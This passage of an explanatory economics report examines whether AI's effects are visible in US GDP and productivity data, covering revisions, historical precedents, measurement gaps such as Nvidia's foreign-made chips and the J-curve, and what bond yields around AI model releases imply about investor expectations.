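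Trammell raises a theoretical exception to the rule that large changes show at once. In an interview with Epoch AI, he argues that measured growth could stay modest for a while even after full automation, when the world already looked very different. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each product, weighted by spending. When a product becomes very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they have with food, and new products start with hardly any share. Most of the weight therefore falls on products that are still fairly hard to make. Trammell has not worked out how strong this effect would be, and he thinks it would be odd for growth to stay near its present rate indefinitely. His argument is a reason to look at more than GDP, but it is too speculative to explain away many years of ordinary growth.

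### Revisions

The first figures for a quarter are partly guesswork. BEA publishes them about a month after the quarter ends, before all the data have arrived, and fills the gaps with estimates. It then publishes a second and a third estimate as better data come in. The Bureau of Economic Analysis gave these annual growth rates for the latest four quarters:

| Quarter | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
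|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | due 23 December |

In September, BEA again raised its estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026, to 2.5 percent. Upward and downward revisions partly cancel out over a year. The first estimates for the four quarters amount to annual growth of 2.1 percent, and the latest ones to 2.4 percent.

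BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Growth before adjusting for prices rose from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), so about 0.6 of the 0.9 points came from higher spending. The other 0.3 came from lower prices than first estimated, which mean that the same spending bought more. Because BEA rounds its figures, either part could be off by about a tenth of a point.

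The price correction mostly affected software. BLS lowered its software price readings for the quarter by about 3 percent, and software's contribution to growth rose by nearly 0.3 percentage points, according to Platypus Economics' *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*. The new prices may well be more accurate, and AI might be one reason software is cheaper. But anyone who took the revision as new evidence of an AI boom would have been relying heavily on one price index.

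President Trump called the first estimate fake and demanded an investigation. Revisions of this size are fairly common, though. Platypus Economics found changes at least as large in 32 of the previous 239 quarters, or about 13 percent.

Revisions to GDP also change productivity figures. BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, The Tribune reports. Early estimates for whole years can also be wrong. In February 2026, before BEA had published GDP for the last quarter of 2025, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent and took it as a sign that earlier investment in AI was starting to pay off, according to Fortune (2026). BLS reported 2.2 percent in March, and by June the figure was 2.3 percent in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*. The difference of about half a point is as large as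 the whole effect that the OECD expects from AI. Brynjolfsson had warned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

Some revisions come years later. In September 2024, BEA revised its accounts back to 2018. This raised measured productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 points a year, according to *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) from the Cleveland Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks. That increase is three times the effect Acemoglu expects from AI. But no plausible revision could hide explosive growth, because a ten-point rise in growth would be 11 times as large as the latest revision to third-quarter GDP.

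### The slowdown of the 1970s and the boom of the 1990s

US productivity grew 2.9 percent a year between 1947 and 1972, then 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1996. Growth returned to 2.9 percent for about ten years before slowing again. These changes were larger than the effects most economists expect from AI, so they are a useful guide to how quickly people would notice those effects.

On the simple test, a fall of 1.4 points takes about five years to detect, so an economist looking only at productivity could not have been confident of the 1973 slowdown until about 1978. Economists could also explain the weak figures as a temporary effect of the oil crisis and the recession that followed. According to the Cleveland Fed, it is widely believed that policymakers recognised the slowdown late and thought the economy could grow faster without inflation than it could. Their mistake probably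 added to the inflation of the 1970s.

The economists James Kahn and Robert Rich developed a model to spot such changes sooner. It assumes that productivity growth switches between a slow state and a fast one, recently estimated at 1.3 and 3.0 percent a year. As new data arrive, the model updates the probability that the economy is in the fast state. It also uses real wages and consumption per hour of work, which tend to follow productivity in the long run. In 2003 Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone were not enough to establish a change in trend.

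Kahn and Rich tested how quickly their model would have detected faster growth by giving it only the data available in August of each year from 1997 to 2000. The estimated probability of fast growth had clearly risen by 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made with hindsight. The model took about as long to detect the slowdown of 2005. The simple test would need three or four years to detect a change of 1.7 points. Kahn and Rich's model is faster because it uses more data and allows only two possible growth rates.

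Applying a model to past events is easier than using it at the time. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (November 2006), Kahn and Rich reported that the underlying trend was still strong despite recent weak data. By 2011, in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, they dated the return of slow growth to 2004. The model has also given false alarms, mostly around recessions, and the figures for 2020 and 2021 showed an apparent boom that soon disappeared.

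The 1990s boom would have been hard to identify at the time with a similar model from the San Francisco Fed, another regional bank of the US central bank. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster ran the model on data ending in 1997. The probability of high growth was rising, more so for labour productivity than for TFP, but neither measure was conclusive. Abdelrahman and Foerster used today's revised figures, so forecasters in 1997 would have been even less certain.

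Using data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent probability of high growth based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. Heavy investment in AI can explain the gap, because it can raise labour productivity without raising TFP. Abdelrahman and Foerster see a resemblance to the mid-1990s and are cautiously optimistic. The resemblance is weak evidence, since a temporary spurt of investment could produce the same pattern. Even if growth returned to its 1990s rate, productivity would rise by about 3 percent a year, which would fit Goldman Sachs's forecast much better than a forecast of explosive growth.

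### Computers, electricity and steam

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Messer (2026) points out in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that growth did not pick up for another decade. The revised data still show slow growth in 1987, so the delay was mostly in the growth itself, although people often cite Solow's remark as a warning that statistics can miss a revolution. Some economists think the statistics also missed part of the gains. Once growth picked up, economists noticed within a few years.

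Electricity took even longer. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity growth in American factories did not speed up until the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David showed in 1990. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved some energy, but a larger gain came from removing the belts that carried power to the machines and rearranging the factory (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, 2025).

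The early Industrial Revolution is the most extreme case. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated British growth in the 1980s and early 1990s and found it much slower than earlier scholars had thought. Output grew by no more than about 2 percent a year before 1830, and output per person by much less. Cotton and iron grew quickly, but most people still worked in trades that had changed little. An industry that makes up 5 percent of the economy and grows by 10 percent a year adds only half a percentage point to total growth. People could see the mills in Manchester, but Britain had no national accounts, so nobody could have detected the change in GDP as it happened.

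### Do the delays apply to AI?

The time it takes to recognise a change in growth depends on the size of the change and the noise in the data. If AI adds a percentage point or less to annual growth, economists could easily still be arguing about it in the late 2030s. No change in US productivity growth since the Second World War has come close to ten percentage points, so the slow recognition of past changes is almost no guide to how long explosive growth would take to recognise.

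The delay between an invention and faster growth could be shorter for AI than for electricity if AI can take over existing jobs without much reorganisation. Messer, who runs an AI company, guesses that AI will take five to eight years to show up in productivity, compared with 15 for computers. Baily and colleagues also expect generative AI to raise productivity, but they point out that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

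They also distinguish technologies by how long the extra growth lasts. The light bulb raised growth only while it was spreading, since a factory that already has good lighting gains nothing from installing it again. The electric motor led to many further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. They think AI resembles the motor and the microscope. If it turned out to be more like the light bulb, economists might never identify its effect in the growth figures. A one-point boost that lasted five years would have only about an even chance of passing the statistical test before it ended.

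Trammell gives a reason why growth could come late and suddenly. In an example he heard from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, she has to write him an email and then discuss its subject with him on a call. An AI system might write the email faster, but she would then have to study it before the call, so she writes it herself. Once AI can also handle the call, it can take over both tasks at once. If much work is like this, AI could become able to do many separate tasks with little effect on output, and ordinary growth would be weaker evidence against a later jump.

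None of these delays is evidence that AI will eventually raise growth. Electricity and computers are famous examples because they did raise productivity. In the 1950s some people expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free, and the productivity statistics showed no sign of that either. Someone who explained this by saying that revolutionary technologies take decades would have been wrong, even though the same explanation was right for electricity. The history of slow starts makes disappointing data weaker evidence against an optimistic forecast, but the forecast still needs evidence about what AI does.

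### The comparison with early 2020

People who expect a sudden transformation sometimes compare the present with early 2020, when economic data were normal while coronavirus infections doubled every few days. US unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to nearly 15 percent in April. There were signs of that rise in the spread of the virus but not in the February unemployment rate.

The arithmetic behind the comparison with an epidemic is sound. If 1,000 Americans have a virus and the number doubles every three days, about a million have it a month later. At the start, only one person in 330,000 is infected, so hospitals look normal whether or not an epidemic is coming. In the same way, AI could grow very quickly for years while its share of the economy was too small to affect GDP.

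In an epidemic, ten times as many infections lead to roughly ten times as many hospital patients within a few weeks. Nobody knows a similar rule for AI. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown rapidly, but a system that can do tasks ten times as long does not necessarily produce ten times as much. Models such as Epoch AI's rely on an assumption about how the share of automated tasks rises with computing power. Trammell calls that part of the method "totally made up", though he can't offer a better one yet.

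Exponential growth can also stop early, so a forecaster who reasons only from the spread of COVID-19 in 2020 will be too confident that rising curves will keep rising. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January if nothing changed. People changed their behaviour, foreign help arrived, and the whole epidemic ended with about 29,000 reported cases.

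Cunningham draws a different lesson from the pandemic. He says a government considering a lockdown in early 2020 needed a clear idea of what would happen without one, and that collecting samples of the virus was no substitute for a theory of how it spreads. Anyone who compares AI to the pandemic should likewise say what is doubling, how it affects output and how soon. For example, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1 percent of world output. If it doubled every year and all of it counted as new output, it would add 0.1 percentage points to world growth in the first year and 3.2 points in the sixth, around 2032. Ordinary growth would be no evidence against that forecast in 2028 but strong evidence against it in 2032.

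## What do GDP and productivity figures leave out or misattribute?

Even a fully revised GDP figure can mislead a forecaster. It counts the money companies spend on building AI, which can make AI look more useful than it is. It also leaves out benefits that nobody pays for, which can make AI look less useful than it is.

### Building AI

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding exports to spending in the country and subtracting imports. Suppose a US company spends $100 million on a data centre, with $75 million going to imported servers and $25 million to American builders and materials. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. If the company buys only the servers, investment and imports both rise by $75 million and GDP stays the same. The subtraction removes foreign production that was counted in investment, so importing the servers does not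 itself reduce GDP.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated the effect of the whole AI build-out on the US economy using FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Spending on data centres and their equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Furman simulated only the spending above the earlier trend, which reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75 percent of this increase went on imports. In the simulation, the build-out raises GDP by 0.3 percent. Adding the effect of the stock-market boom raises the figure to 0.6 percent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Since the extra spending began in mid-2024, the 0.6 percent amounts to roughly 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Furman notes that the estimate comes from a single model. It also excludes any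 productivity gains from AI.

Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025, and some commentators took this to mean that AI was behind nearly all economic growth. But the calculation did not subtract imports. When Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga subtracted them in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the contribution of technology investment to annualised growth in the first quarter fell from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. It was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third.

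Without the data-centre boom, some of the money and workers would have gone to other projects. According to Furman, private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. In his simulation, higher interest rates offset part of the boom.

A strong quarter driven by construction is therefore no evidence that AI is transforming the economy. Building a data centre adds as much to GDP as building a stadium at the same cost. Growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next. If the company in the example builds an identical data centre the following year, construction adds nothing to growth. If it then stops building, construction subtracts $25 million from the change in GDP, even if the finished data centres are used more than before.

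Sales from a finished data centre can also count towards GDP. Carpinelli and her co-authors explain that a personal ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and computing that an AI company rents to train a new model can count as investment in research. A subscription that a car manufacturer buys for its staff is an input, like steel, and adds nothing to GDP unless the manufacturer produces more. The three economists expect sales from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as building them did. They base this on rental prices. A rack of AI chips that costs about $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If they are right, AI could soon add noticeably to GDP before it has made other industries any more productive. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes tracking whether AI's effects spread beyond investment, and finds limited signs of this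 so far in output and jobs.

### American designs in foreign chips

US statisticians count an imported AI chip as entirely foreign, even if American engineers designed it. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives an example in which Nvidia pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker sells it to an American data centre for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, but the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it, so the statisticians record no export but still subtract the full $50,000 as an import. The sale adds nothing to GDP when it should add $30,000.

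Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't have this problem, because they bring the product home before adding their profit. In an example ColoradoBiz quotes from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a shop that imports a sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000 adds about $500 to GDP.

Epoch AI estimates that the missing value lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Furman's simulation without the stock market finds that the build-out has added the same amount to GDP since 2024. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at the same exponential rate, the error would approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028, though few companies sustain such growth for long.

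Gross domestic income is a partial check, because it includes Nvidia's profits. If GDP were missing a boom because some profits went unrecorded, income should be growing much faster than GDP. In the third quarter of 2026 the two grew at almost the same rate, though income figures have large errors of their own.

### Free and better services

Suppose a family stops paying an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return and uses a free chatbot instead. It spends the $300 on a weekend trip, and the accountant finds other work. GDP is the same, but the family now has both a tax return and a trip. Economists can estimate such gains by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a free service. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have used this method to build a broader measure called GDP-B.

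Improvements in paid services are also hard to measure. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that Americans spend about $250 billion a year on AI computing, roughly 0.8 percent of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) explains that GDP already includes this spending, but each dollar buys more as chips become more efficient. After also accounting for better algorithms, Korinek and McKelvey find that quality-adjusted AI output grew about 2,600 percent a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026).

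At that rate, output is 27 times as large after a year. Weighted by AI's share of spending, and with growth compounding through the year, that would raise GDP growth by about

0.008 × ln 27 = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The estimate of 2.6 percentage points is more than the entire 2.4 percent by which the US economy grew in the past year, but it is best read as an upper limit. It tracks computing power and efficiency, and 27 times as much computing is unlikely to be 27 times as useful. Also, when businesses buy the AI, any benefit should also appear in what they sell.

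### The productivity J-curve

When companies reorganise around a new technology, they clean up their data, retrain staff and redesign procedures. The accounts record most of this as an ordinary cost, although it is an investment. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes how measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call the productivity J-curve.

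A hypothetical company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, five of them stop producing goods and work on reorganising the company around AI. Each year of reorganisation costs $500,000 in lost output and raises production by $200,000 a year from then on.

| Year | Goods produced | Unrecorded investment | Measured productivity growth | Growth with investment included |
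|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0m | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | $9.5m | $0.5m | −5.0% | 0% |
| 3 | $9.7m | $0.5m | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 4 | $10.4m | 0 | 7.2% | 2.0% |

Measured productivity falls by 5 percent in year 2, although everyone is working as hard as before. It rises by 7.2 percent in year 4, mainly because five people went back to producing goods. A forecaster who took either figure at face value would be badly wrong. Both measures show a gain of 4 percent over the whole period, so the error affects the timing of the growth but not its eventual size.

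The measured growth rate is too low only while unrecorded investment is rising. In year 3 it is about right, because the company spends the same amount on reorganisation as in year 2. Companies would have to increase such spending by 1 percent of GDP, or about $340 billion, in one year for the J-curve to lower measured US growth by one percentage point.

A disappointing figure alone does not show that a J-curve is under way, because a company whose reorganisation failed would show the same fall in year 2, with no later jump. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February 2026 that AI might or might not have a J-curve. To show that it does, economists would need evidence that companies are reorganising on a large scale and that those which finished earlier now produce more.

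### When the order of events matters

People change how they divide their spending as they get richer, so a product's growth counts for more in GDP at some times than at others. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that this makes GDP growth a poor guide to which of two possible futures is more prosperous.

Suppose people spend 80 percent of their money on food and 20 percent on entertainment, and the supply of each will double. Doubling the supply of food reduces its share of spending to 50 percent, while doubling the supply of entertainment doesn't change how people divide their spending. When the supply of a product doubles, real GDP rises by a factor of about 2^*s*, where *s* is the average of the product's shares of spending before and after the change.

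| | Food doubles first | Entertainment doubles first |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more food | 2^0.65 = 1.57 | 2^0.65 = 1.57 |
| Effect of more entertainment | 2^0.50 = 1.41 | 2^0.20 = 1.15 |
| Total rise in real GDP | 2.22 times | 1.80 times |

In both cases people end up with exactly twice as much of everything, but real GDP rises by 122 percent if food becomes plentiful first and by 80 percent if entertainment does. More entertainment adds more to GDP when food is already plentiful, because people then spend a larger share of their money on entertainment. The order would stop mattering only if everyone divided their budget in the same proportions, however rich they became.

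For the same reason, a sector can improve enormously and still contribute little to growth. If the price of something halves and people buy less than twice as much of it, they spend less on it. A product whose supply doubles every year adds 3.5 percent to GDP each year if it accounts for 5 percent of spending, but only 0.7 percent if it accounts for 1 percent. In an interview with Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold while computing's share of the economy has fallen. AI may be an exception for now. Patel also notes that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist, because people keep finding more valuable uses for computing.

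New products can even lower GDP growth. In another of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People are better off, but as they spend a larger share of their money on music, GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

None of this is a reason to dismiss the ordinary growth figures for 2026. Trammell accepts that, within a decade, the years with higher GDP are nearly always more prosperous. His argument is about technological paths over 20 years or more. Despite this argument, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth will eventually peak at more than ten times its present rate.

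### Has AI already raised productivity?

Brynjolfsson thinks the gains are already visible. In February 2026 BLS cut its estimate of the jobs that US employers had added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. He used these figures to estimate that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the past decade's average. He concluded that the economy was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

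Some of this evidence soon weakened. Fourth-quarter growth was far lower than 3.7 percent, and official productivity growth for 2025 was below both Brynjolfsson's estimate and the 3.0 percent that CME Group lists for 2024. His estimate fit better with productivity growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, which BLS first put at 2.8 percent.

The productivity figures also have explanations that don't involve AI. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* points out that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950. It also cites tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from low-productivity industries such as farming. If ten people produce $100 an hour each and ten others produce $40 each, the average is $70. If five of the second group leave, the average rises to $80 even though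 nobody has become more productive. Similarly, Keynes suggests in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* that a higher minimum wage in Britain may have eliminated low-paid jobs and so raised average productivity.

Comparisons between industries support Brynjolfsson somewhat better. Keynes describes research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis which found that productivity growth had risen most in the US industries where workers said AI saved them the most time. The comparison allows for each industry's growth before the pandemic, but industries that innovate quickly may both adopt AI early and improve for other reasons. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) also finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, though the result is less robust under other assumptions. It estimates the effect indirectly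 because the US accounts have no separate entry for AI.

Four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), are more sceptical than Brynjolfsson. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, published in November, they find that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large effects eventually.

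AI could be contributing to the productivity pickup now, even if it didn't start it. In the figures CME Group lists, productivity grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, only slightly faster than the 2.2 percent average since late 2019. That is consistent with a modest effect from AI. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish article on research at the Federal Reserve, puts AI's contribution to productivity growth so far at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. Furman also sees signs of a small gain but calls them debatable.

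Brynjolfsson and the Federal Reserve economists may therefore disagree by only about half a percentage point a year. National productivity data would take decades to show an effect that small, so better evidence must come from individual firms and industries. A gain of half a point would fit the OECD's forecast and provide little evidence about the chance of explosive growth later.

### How much growth could the figures hide?

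A rough upper limit comes from adding the errors together under generous assumptions:

| Source of error | Assumption | Growth hidden in one year |
|---|---|---|
| American chip design | Epoch AI's estimate | 0.3 points |
| Better AI | Quality-adjusted output counts in full | 2.6 points |
| Free services | Worth $1,000 more to each adult than the year before | 0.8 points |
| Reorganisation | Unrecorded spending rises by 1 percent of GDP | 1.0 point |

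The total is 4.7 points, so true growth could be about 7 percent when measured growth is 2.4 percent. The real error is probably much smaller, because the table counts some gains twice (better AI is one reason free services become more valuable) and the estimate in the second row is very high. Still, ordinary GDP figures can't rule out a gain as large as the one Goldman Sachs forecasts.

Explosive growth would be far harder to hide. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* suggests that hard-to-measure AI output could become the majority of economic activity. But for free services to hide even ten percentage points of growth a year, their value to every American adult would have to rise by $12,000 in one year and by at least as much the next. If unrecorded reorganisation were hiding the growth instead, it would make up about a quarter of the economy's output after three years, and by then companies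 would be telling their shareholders where so much of their workers' time had gone. Once spending on reorganisation stopped rising so fast, measured growth would catch up.

If GDP growth stayed slow for the reasons Trammell gives, anyone who had bet on fast GDP growth, as William MacAskill has, would lose even if GDP were measured better. Forecasters who expect a transformation that GDP would miss should name another measure before the GDP figures are published.

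## Do financial markets expect a transformation?

GDP measures what an economy has already produced, while bond prices depend on what people expect. If investors thought AI would soon make them much richer, or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them higher interest rates. Long-term rates could therefore rise years before growth did.

The relevant rates here are real interest rates. Several governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield (the yearly return from holding them until the government repays) is already a real interest rate. The US version is called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS).

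### From growth to interest rates

Whether someone saves one more dollar depends partly on how much they will value it later. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and economists often assume that its value to someone who consumes *C* a year is *C*^(−γ). The curvature parameter γ measures how quickly this value falls as consumption rises. If a person's consumption doubles, they value an extra dollar half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

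A dollar saved today becomes 1 + *r* dollars next year. The saver is impatient and discounts next year at a rate ρ. There is also a chance δ that a catastrophe kills everyone first, in which case the savings are worth nothing. Saving and spending are equally attractive when

C₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ)/(1 + ρ) × C₁^(−γ)

If consumption grows at a rate *g*, then C₁ = (1 + *g*)C₀, and

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

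When all the rates are small, this is close to

r = ρ + γg + δ

With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and no risk of catastrophe, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. If γ is 2, the rates are 5 and 61 percent. A 5 percent yearly risk of extinction would add about 5 points to the ordinary rate.

These figures assume that everyone is certain about future growth. Uncertainty makes a large difference because a bond's price is an average over possible futures, weighted by how much people would value a dollar in each. People would value a dollar very little after years of explosive growth, so that future adds almost nothing to the price. The table shows the resulting real rates if investors see some chance of growth jumping from 2 to 30 percent five years from now, with γ at 1.

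| Chance of explosive growth | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 percent | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 20 percent | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 50 percent | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| 80 percent | 11.8% | 8.6% |

An 80 percent chance of a transformation would be unmistakable in either rate, but a 10 percent chance would raise the 30-year rate by less than half a point, and many other things can cause a rise of that size.

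Uncertainty can also push rates down, because people who fear a bad outcome save more. If growth follows a bell curve, uncertainty lowers the rate in the formula by γ² times the variance of growth, divided by two. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reduction is 2 percentage points. News that raised both expected growth and the uncertainty about it could therefore leave interest rates unchanged.

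### The argument from low rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 to 50 years. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) At the end of 2022, the 10-year and 30-year US real rates were both 1.6 percent. In 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent. They concluded that either advanced AI was a long way off or investors were making a very expensive mistake.

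Their first evidence that growth and interest rates move together comes from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be higher too. At a US rate of 1.6 percent, a straight line fitted to the 10-year data implies annual growth of 2.6 percent over the following decade. The three economists warn against relying too heavily on this line. The periods overlap, the four economies tend to boom and slump together, and real rates in these data never exceeded 5 percent, so nobody can check whether the line holds at the rates that explosive growth would imply.

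A later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries over about 30 years. For countries without inflation-linked bonds, the economists estimated real rates by subtracting the forecasters' expected inflation and an estimate of the government's default risk from ordinary bond yields. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth, and they tended to rise when forecasters raised their growth forecasts. This is better evidence than the four-country comparison because it uses the growth people expected at the time. Some earlier studies, which mostly used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates.

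The formula depends on how much people will value an extra dollar, and growth need not reduce that value. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Trammell has shown that a stream of new products could keep extra money valuable however rich people became. For example, people who expected to be rich in 2040 might still save for a treatment that gave them 20 more healthy years. Chow and colleagues accept that the prospect of fast growth would not raise rates in such a case, though the prospect of extinction still would.

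They have a good case against anyone who thinks investors are confident of explosive growth within a few years. Their claim about 30 to 50 years is weaker. By the table's arithmetic, a 20 percent chance of explosive growth would have added only 0.8 points to the 30-year rate, and nobody knows to within 0.8 points what the rate would otherwise have been. In Benzell and Fradkin's interview *Basil Halperin*, Halperin now describes the argument as a "sanity check", mainly on the shortest forecasts.

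### Yields around the release of new models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so it helps to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. They should have risen if investors thought better AI meant faster growth.

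To see whether chance could explain this, the two economists picked random dates in the same years and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found falls as large as the real ones about 4 percent of the time with 15 trading days on either side of each date, and 13 percent of the time with 30 days. A second test, which shifts the yields in time, gave 8 and 15 percent. The evidence for all 30 releases together is therefore suggestive but not strong.

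The result becomes stronger when the economists separate good news from bad. Forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their median date for general AI around 17 of the releases and moved it back around the other 13. The falls in yields were concentrated around the 17 releases that brought the date forward. Falls that large occurred around random dates less than 1 percent of the time for the shorter window and 4 percent for the longer one. Yields changed little around the 13 disappointing releases, which is odd, since bad news ought to have the opposite effect to good news. The economists suggest that even the disappointing releases may have been mildly good news, because they did not make forecasters doubt that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

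If we take the interest-rate formula literally, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or see less risk of catastrophe. The average release lowered real rates at horizons beyond ten years by 0.098 percentage points. Dividing by a γ of 2 gives a fall of 0.049 points in expected annual growth. Over 30 releases this adds up to 1.5 points, which would be most of the US economy's trend growth.

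Alternatively, each release may have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.9 points in total. That would require a starting chance of at least 2.9 percent a year, unless other news raised it between releases. A yearly chance of 2.9 percent amounts to nearly 60 percent over 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Both results are so extreme that the simple formula is probably the wrong way to interpret these falls.

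Andrews and Farboodi relied on that formula in their 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024. They read the falls in yields as lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. The 2026 version still reports those figures but notes that they depend on the model, and describes several ways yields could fall while expected growth rises. It concludes only that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously. That claim is easier to defend, but it no longer indicates whether investors expect the effects to be good.

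Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that the result also depends on which models are counted. He studied the releases of 24 closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, and 23 open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all 47, the change was roughly zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back.

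Open and closed models use similar technology, so beliefs about what AI can do are unlikely to explain the opposite movements around their releases. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from a model, or how widely firms will use it. The release dates might also have coincided with unrelated news. He warns that there are few data points, and the rise around open models is less certain than the fall around closed ones.

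### Three ways for good news to lower yields

One explanation is that AI makes the US government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, points out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. When slower growth costs the government a dollar of revenue, its spending falls by only about eight cents, according to Congressional Budget Office figures. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors fully allowed for this, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points.

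Across the 17 releases studied, 10-year yields fell by an average of 0.09 percentage points over 15 days. By the study's calculation, extra growth of only about 0.013 percentage points a year would explain that fall. A fall in yields can therefore mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts by 0.049 percentage points or raised them by 0.013, depending on the economic model.

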